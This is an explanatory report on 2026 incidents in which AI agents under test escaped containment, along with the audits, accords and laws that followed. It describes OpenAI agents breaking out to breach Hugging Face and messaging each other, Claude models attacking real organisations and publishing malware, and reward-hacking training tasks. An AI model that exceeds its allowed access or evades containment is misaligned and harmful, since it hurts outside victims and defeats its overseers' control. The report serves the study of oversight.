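In July 2026, a containment failure at OpenAI harmed Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Agents left the environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them solve the test. They obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's published timeline includes several points at which its staff could have intervened.

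| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | One team saw some of this at about the time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Had taken control of an internal service | Shut the service down and began repairs |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again by another route | Had resumed testing on 7 July |
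| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–21 July | | Noticed, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

OpenAI had switched off its product classifiers to measure what the models could do without them. It says that its production guardrails would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The remaining safeguards were isolation and monitoring, and monitoring successfully raised alerts twice. On 27 June responders traced the activity to the right test, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. After the second alert, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents were passing messages to each other, although another team had seen this in May.

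So the weak point was the step between an alarm and a decision, which unannounced drills are meant to exercise. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned they already had been.

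METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, later published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' actions much more closely than the staff's, although the staff's decisions are probably more useful for other companies to study.

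### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated to April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped its cyber tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July.

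Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, left the internet available, so the models did not have to break out of anything to reach it. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. Only one of the three models involved stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real.

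Anthropic did not notice for about three months. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed either. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had begun a company-wide security effort in early April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran. For most, it only used software to review a sample of transcripts afterwards.

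Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If a company reviews a random 10% of its runs, it has a 47% chance of including at least one of six bad ones. For a 95% chance, it would have to review about 39%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in the company's account suggests its systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is probably too strong, since a later sample might have included one of the six runs, but Anthropic's existing checks did not find them in three months.

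Independent evaluators had trouble too. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times, using several models with their normal safeguards off and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet, according to rud.is. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The runs began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

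All three organisations were testing models for dangerous abilities, which governments and safety frameworks encourage. Such testing was among the first promises that developers made to the White House, and a list of completed actions would count these tests as successes. Most conditions in safety frameworks apply when a company releases a model, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so even a perfect rule on releases would not have helped.

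### California's allegations

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public by claiming that it tested them under strict control. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, which would make this a case about broken commitments as well as bad security. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53.

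The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases with sensitive health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

No court has tested these claims. OpenAI said publicly in August, before California sued, that the models' actions were unintended, that they did not affect its customers' data, and that the tests did not resemble the conditions under which it offers its products. The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. In its August report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and contacted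 Hugging Face the next day. In both accounts, Hugging Face discovered the attack first.

The figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control. An agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that breaks into a company could each count as one incident. Depending on the number of tests, 80 incidents could also be a higher or lower rate than Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000.

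### Repairs and pauses

OpenAI's first repair, on 5 and 6 July, blocked the weaknesses that the agents had used, but on 8 July agents reached the internet through a different one that nobody had known about. OpenAI's later plan is broader and includes stronger isolation, regular automated attacks on its own defences, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a central process for responding to incidents. The incident process addresses the failure of 27 June most directly, though OpenAI will have to practise it as well as write it down.

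Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It built a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. It also asked outside testers to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, tell the model explicitly what it may attack, and monitor the tests as they run.

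Anthropic then ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. It found no case in which a model had broken a test environment's containment to reach something forbidden. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to harm outside the tests. These results are useful evidence about the past, but they don't show how well the new classifier works against a model that is trying to avoid it.

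Some of the repairs concern model training. Models learn partly by trial and error on practice tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. In April, before the incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June. After the incidents, Anthropic paused the riskier tasks for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

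In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks and put it into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause such behaviour, but weaker evidence of how much the April clean-up achieved, because bad tasks were much more concentrated in the experiment than in ordinary training.

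Anthropic also tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still "at concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might therefore behave better in a real environment, or they might wrongly conclude that it is simulated, as Mythos 5 did with the real internet.

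OpenAI's new safeguards have had a harder test, and they did not reliably keep agents off the internet. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, three weeks after the largest run restarted, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. This was much less serious than a break-in, and OpenAI told the public within days.

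OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within the scope of its tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This decision is costly, which makes it better evidence of commitment than another policy document. Anthropic has no plan to release its internal "Model 2" either, but that model may be too specialised to sell (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Withholding a model prevents users from harming the public with it, but does not limit what the model might do inside the company, where the July attack began.

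### Did the commitments fail?

The case that the safeguards failed is straightforward. Anthropic had promised classifiers and access controls, but 50,000 people used its models for eleven months with no classifiers and little access control. OpenAI had promised to test its models safely, and its tests ended in an attack on another company. Damage, an outside tip or another company's announcement revealed several of the failures. In April, for example, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had gained access to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks.

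The other reading is that commitments can work by making failures public and getting them fixed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish regular Risk Reports, and the second corrected the first. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records and, as a result, warn organisations that did not know anyone had broken into their systems. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, thought slightly better of the company after the August report. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them.

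On the second reading, the companies get too much credit if every disclosure is counted as voluntary. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role quiet for long. Anthropic's disclosure of the classifier gap is more impressive, because outsiders would probably never have found the gap. But Anthropic also withheld one incident from the August report entirely. An instance of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had asked to review a draft, rated that incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the report but has not done so.

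Commitments to report incidents worked better in 2026 than commitments to protect against them. Reporting is useful because a company can't repair a gap it doesn't know about, and its competitors can check for the same gap, but reporting alone does not strengthen protection. The September incident suggests that disclosure and repair have not yet made OpenAI's test environments secure. Nobody has published incident rates from before and after the repairs, so it is unclear whether such incidents are becoming less common.

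### More incidents or better detection?

Developers reported far more of these incidents in the summer of 2026 than before. As with near misses, better detection can raise the count even while the danger falls. If a developer had 100 incidents last year and found 10% of them, it would have reported 10. If it cuts the number to 50 this year but finds 60% of them through better monitoring, it will report 30.

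Anthropic's count of known incidents rose from zero to three in two days because the company searched for them. All three had happened earlier, some of them months earlier, so a chart of incidents by date of discovery would misleadingly show a sudden outbreak in late July. The search may have missed others, since it covered only cyber evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet.

Some of the increase in incidents is probably real. Newer models are much better at cyberattacks, and developers let more agents work for longer with less supervision. Anthropic has run cyber tests since February 2025. If its review covered the older runs, better detection can't explain why the earliest incident the review found dates to April 2026.

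Developers could separate the two effects by running the same detector over old and new transcripts and reporting incidents per 100,000 runs by the date they happened. They could also publish how long each incident lasted before anyone noticed and whether the company or an outsider noticed first. A developer that improves its monitoring should find incidents sooner and learn of fewer of them from victims.

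## Audits and inspections

An outside auditor might have caught some of these failures sooner, for instance by sending a test request through Anthropic's feedback platforms. In autumn 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers work with their internal systems, and six companies promised the White House they would bring in auditors or evaluators. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

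### How an audit can lower risk

Auditors can find faults that a company has missed. Managers who expect an audit may also fix things they would otherwise neglect. A finding that the public or a regulator reads can force a company to make a repair it keeps postponing.

Suppose a developer's safeguards have ten serious faults. The agreed scope of the audit includes six of them, the auditor finds three, and the company repairs two, or a fifth of the total. If the auditor had found all six and the company had still repaired two thirds of the faults reported to it, it would have repaired four. Even the most skilled auditor would not find the four faults outside the scope.

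Outside tests of AI models have mostly been narrow. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened earlier in development. It also reveals little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo, a lab that tests models for signs of deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do deeper evaluations. The argument still seems right, since the main model in the July attack was never going to reach a final pre-release test.

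Advance notice also weakens an audit, but only for faults the company knows about. A developer that knows its monitoring has lapsed can restart it for the week of an announced visit. Anthropic didn't know its classifiers were off, so it could not have hidden the gap from auditors even with advance notice.

The developer usually chooses its auditor, who may want to be hired again. According to Stan Ventures, a secondary source, OpenAI compensates outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and never makes payment depend on a favourable result. This removes the most direct incentive to favour the company, but assessors who depend on OpenAI for future access still have a reason to soften their criticism.

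Audits deter neglect more when a bad finding has worse consequences for the company. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year to maintain, an auditor has a 50% chance of noticing its absence, and the fine is $1 million, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. The expected fine is $500,000, so a company that compared only these amounts would skip the safeguard. It would need another reason to keep it, such as fear of bad publicity, fear of losing customers or a manager's conscience.

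A weak audit can also mislead people. As with Anthropic's check of its training data, a clean result means little if the audit would have missed most faults. Thorough and careless auditors can both report finding no serious problems, so readers need to know an audit's scope and methods before they are reassured by its report.

The certified Danish workplaces showed that an outsider's visit is not always enough by itself. Audits of AI can also create danger. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had acted beyond the boundaries of the tests during evaluations by two of its outside testing partners.

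### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best-documented review of an AI developer's safety claims in 2026 covered one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The worry is that a model that can do researchers' jobs might advance AI, or some other dangerous science, faster than people can manage the consequences.

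Most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work on their own had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the access its researchers had. Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for faster AI research, and the survey questions. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It also used material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions about another Anthropic report. This access let METR examine the survey closely, but it saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up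 conversations with employees.

Five of the 16 employees had not initially chosen the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question as Anthropic defined it, so the accurate result was that 15 employees believed the model was below the threshold and one answer was missing.

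METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. The form's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. Anthropic told them in the opening line that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level, and in the key table it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

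An even bigger problem was that the lowest answer on the form, "unlikely", covered any chance of success within three months below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have ticked this box, so sixteen such answers would be compatible with a large risk. METR also doubted that employees could estimate the model's abilities well, because its own experiments had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work.

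The reviewers also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but a model might still speed up progress dramatically if it wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen nothing else. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any key field of research. The verdict alone doesn't show this weakness in Anthropic's evidence, which matters because a company that reaches the right answer by a bad method may get the wrong one next time.

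The changes were mostly to wording. METR dropped two objections in a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. One correction would disclose the missing answer, and the other would make clear that the question assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. Both would make the report more accurate, but neither would add evidence or directly protect anyone.

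METR's recommendations could have more effect. METR asked Anthropic to survey more people, word the questions neutrally and offer an answer such as "less than 1%". It also suggested tracking how much the company spends on AI research and how efficient its algorithms become. This tracking might reveal an acceleration before employees notice it. The review gave METR no power to make Anthropic adopt the recommendations.

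The review also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. It began on 6 March 2026, and METR delivered both versions on 27 April, when the public was already using the model. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Reviewing an old model can still improve the argument for the next one if the developer reuses the improved method.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it requested no redactions. A veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because the harshest ones might never appear. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if nothing was published. METR (2026) disclosed that its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol similarly needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

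The most serious known error in the February report was in a part that METR didn't review. METR examined the section on automated research but not the two on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic's assessment had overlooked the unscreened feedback platforms. Reviewing those sections might not have exposed the error, because a reviewer who checks the reasoning in a company's report can find a weak survey but is unlikely to find a platform that the report never mentions. To find one, the reviewer needs a list of every place where the model runs and permission to send test requests to each.

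### METR moves into Anthropic's offices

METR has since gained much better access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

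Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can still demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. This is a large improvement on the spring review. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

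A team that works in the building can notice things that nobody thought to put in a report. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, so an engineer who knows that a filter is missing on some platform can mention it informally. A permanent team also makes it harder for a company to make its practices look better just before a visit.

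Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. METR has similar access but not similar authority, because a bank inspector works for a regulator and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. But METR's researchers depend on Anthropic for their access, and they may come to share its assumptions after months in the same office.

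Anthropic plans three tiers of access for evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. METR has said it lacks expertise in such weapons, so the specialists in the subject where Anthropic made its mistake currently have the weakest rights. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's access after the review.

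### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company too. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their shared aim as examining how well models follow their developers' intentions and how well safeguards work, but the four organisations have quite different roles.

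Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the most detailed terms. It says a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. The team will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

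METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It can examine intermediate versions of the model and the records of OpenAI's monitors, so it may find failures that the monitors missed. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of the tests that OpenAI runs after training, and Transluce and OpenAI plan another eight weeks in early 2027. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

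If METR finds bad behaviour that the monitors overlooked, OpenAI will learn something about how well the monitors work that it could not learn from its own alerts. The new assessments are also far longer than the investigation after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers in that investigation had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were sometimes wrong or overconfident.

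Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, criticises the new terms because OpenAI approves many of the assessors' team members and can choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar objection in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

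Access to staff matters because employees often know about a problem before it appears in any document. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor might have learned of the danger in time by talking freely to those employees, but probably not from model outputs and training records alone.

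Under Apollo's terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. Someone who wants to report a manager's mistake may well decide to keep quiet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's explanation that it can publish information from discussions with approved employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say that it refused.

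OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Mowshowitz leaves open whether the firings were justified but thinks they could discourage others from talking to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the July attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly.

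OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors already have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

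Some limits on an assessor's access are reasonable, because studying one training run doesn't require every secret in the company, and each additional account gives attackers another way in. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they might make the company look bad. But Anthropic has similar secrets to protect and gave METR much broader access a month earlier, so security alone can't explain the difference in access.

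Mowshowitz's most important objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed to study internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, but its agreed task is narrower. An assessor could conclude that the monitors work well without asking why staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June.

Publication terms also vary. Apollo will write two public reports and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish what it learns about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which included the model behind most of the July attack. Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contract with OpenAI. That would make it a poor check on the company's honesty, though its findings may lead to repairs sooner because they go straight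 to the people who train the models.

### The White House accord

OpenAI links its new assessments to the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is one page long and describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from gaining access to other systems in unintended ways;
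- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and ensures that someone fixes any problem;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from both and oversees repairs.

This design is sensible in theory. The internal team can test the controls every day, the outsider can test the internal team, and the board can order repairs. It would have suited the problem at OpenAI, where people saw warnings but did not act on them. It also covers what happens inside a company before a release.

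The weakness is that no outsider can make the company do any of it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, though the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes it as voluntary.

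The deadlines came on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to CNA, the companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

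A company can meet most of these deadlines without completing an audit. Hiring an auditor requires only a signed contract, and a board committee can meet once and look at a plan. The auditor is also due a month before the standards it would presumably check, which is an odd order. This may do no harm if the auditor helps improve the standards. Either way, an announcement in January that a company has fulfilled its commitments will be very little evidence about the quality of its controls.

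A test result would be a better early sign. For example, the auditor could run an agent in a sealed environment with a deliberate gap and record how long staff take to notice the gap and shut the agent down. The company could then publish the response time, withhold the details of the gap, and repeat the test after making repairs.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois made outside audits a legal requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance.

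Neither California nor New York requires such audits. California's legislators removed them from SB 53, and *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

The Illinois law deals with some of the conflicts of interest that the accord leaves to the companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and on screening them for conflicts. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still hires its own auditor, so an auditor known for harsh reports may find fewer clients.

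The public will get a "high-level summary" within 30 days of the developer receiving the report. The summary may reveal that a company broke its framework, but it may not show which safeguard failed or for how long. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, as Wilson Sonsini points out, so harmed users cannot use it to sue over a bad audit.

NYU Stern explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. This is the main limit of audits. An auditor can easily establish that a company broke a promise to notify law enforcement immediately, but if the promise reads "we may notify", as xAI's now does, hardly anything would count as a violation. Audits could therefore encourage developers to write weaker promises, much as some companies under pressure dropped their emissions targets before anyone could record a failure. To prevent this, auditors could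 also report each promise that a developer has weakened since the previous year.

The law has one advantage over every voluntary arrangement: a developer can't end the audits when they become embarrassing. It also gives staff another way to raise warnings, by requiring large developers to maintain an anonymous reporting process and update employees monthly on what has happened to their concerns. An auditor who checks that process could find out whether managers act on warnings, which OpenAI's embedded assessors are not assigned to do.

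### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Independence | Access or scope | Publication | Power to compel repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, spring 2026 | Outside non-profit; Anthropic chose it | Selected documents and answers about one section of a report | Anthropic could veto it | None |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Outside non-profit; Anthropic chose it | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; METR can dispute redactions | None announced |
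| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | OpenAI chose them and approves many team members | Agreed models, records and staff | Varies; OpenAI can redact | None announced |
| White House accord | Each company chooses its auditor | Controls, monitoring and detection | Reports go to a board committee | The company's own board |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Each company hires its auditor; no mutual financial interest | Compliance with the law and internal controls | High-level public summary | Attorney General can enforce the law |

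METR's researchers inside Anthropic seem most likely to uncover unknown faults, because they can follow up on whatever they find. The Illinois audits will probably be shallower, but a regulator can act on a broken rule even if the company objects. No state has combined these advantages by giving a legally required auditor the access that METR has now.

Without waiting for a law, developers could make audit findings harder to ignore by publishing each one with a repair date and letting the auditor test the repair before anyone marks it complete. METR sent Anthropic its first list of objections to the survey on 25 March 2026. If Anthropic kept a public list of open findings, anyone could check whether its next survey let employees answer "less than 1%".

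## Staff training

A public list of repairs puts pressure on managers, but in an emergency a company depends on whoever is on call. Two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitors raised an alert, and its on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Companies usually respond to such mistakes by training people.

Training reduces harm only if employees attend, learn something, and then change how they work in ways that prevent harm. An employer can document attendance with a list of names and test knowledge with a quiz. To measure behaviour, someone has to watch people work, and a change in harm may take years to become visible.

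### How much survives at each step

*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2011) covers 22 randomised trials from 1996 to 2007. Much of the training was brief. Of the 34 programmes whose number of sessions the reviewers could determine, 23 had only one.

The results are in standard deviations. An effect of 1 means the average trained worker did better than about 84% of untrained workers, if scores follow a bell curve.

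One of the trials measured every step after attendance, from knowledge to working habits to symptoms. Computer users at an American university attended two three-hour sessions on how to set up and use their workstations. Their knowledge rose by 1.45 standard deviations and their working habits improved by 1.16. Two weeks later, the effect on aches and pains ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the symptom. Two weeks may be too short for a sore neck to recover, but the other trials followed people for months and mostly showed the same decline in effect from knowledge to symptoms.

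*How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) combined 157 studies and also found smaller effects at each later step.

| What changed | Adequate trials in Robson and colleagues | Their median effect | Average effect in Bisbey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 2.52 | 1.18 |
| Behaviour at work | 6 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| Injuries, illness and other safety outcomes | 5 | −0.04 | 0.26 |

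Robson and colleagues found strong evidence that training changes behaviour but insufficient evidence that it improves health. They still recommend training, but warn employers not to expect large health benefits from it.

Training could still be useful despite the −0.04. The negative results behind that figure came from two studies of office workers who reported their own pain. Three trials on farm accidents, skin disease and cuts from box cutters each found a tiny benefit of 0.05 or 0.06. The box-cutter trial, which gave supermarket workers 15 minutes of instruction, was so imprecise that the true effect could be from −0.39 to 0.51. The other two were more precise but are still consistent with a benefit of up to about 0.3. Bisbey and colleagues' average of 0.26 is within that range, so the two reviews conflict less than they appear to in the table.

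An effect of 0.26 is modest. It would make the average trained group safer than about 60% of untrained groups, compared with 50% if training did nothing.

Part of the decline is real, since workers can learn to lift correctly and still hurt their backs because the shelves are too high. Measurement also accounts for part of it. Injuries are rare and depend heavily on luck, so a trial large enough to detect better habits can easily miss a small drop in injuries.

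Two findings from the newer research are discouraging for AI developers. Bisbey and colleagues found that training generally had weaker effects when it aimed to protect outsiders, such as patients or customers, rather than employees, and most of the people an AI developer's safety training should protect are outsiders. *The Effects of Industry Risk Level on Safety Training Outcomes* (2022), which combined 100 samples of workers, reports an effect of 0.87 on safety knowledge but only 0.25 on safety participation. Participation means what employees do for safety beyond following the rules, such as telling a manager about a danger. AI developers need this from an engineer who notices that a filter is missing.

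Trainees also liked the training, with an average effect of 0.92 on their reactions in Bisbey and colleagues' data. A company that judges its courses by feedback forms will therefore think they work better than they do.

Training can look much more effective in studies that only compare trained with untrained people. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a review of research on young workers, describes a study that followed 755 of them in France. Those who had learned about workplace safety at school had about half as many injuries. But they were not randomly assigned to that education, and schools that teach safety may also send their students to safer employers.

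### Watching a video or practising the task

In 2006, Michael Burke and colleagues combined 95 studies of safety training, with about 21,000 participants in total, and sorted the training into three levels of engagement. Lectures, videos and pamphlets were the least engaging, feedback and interactive computer courses came next, and hands-on practice was the most engaging. According to *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, they concluded that the most engaging methods were about three times as effective as the least engaging.

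Burke's review compared the average result of all the hands-on programmes with the average result of all the lectures. This comparison is weak because a company that pays for realistic practice may also have better equipment and more careful managers, and its workers may face different dangers. Robson and colleagues note that when they looked only at the studies in Burke's review that had a comparison group, the effect on health was small, at about 0.25, and appeared only with the most engaging training.

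Robson and colleagues preferred trials that randomly assigned people to more or less engaging training. This design avoids most of these problems, but only three adequate trials measured behaviour. The median advantage of the more engaging method was 0.06, close to zero. All three trials tested a single session, and two of those sessions took less than an hour, so they provide little evidence about what a year of practice would do.

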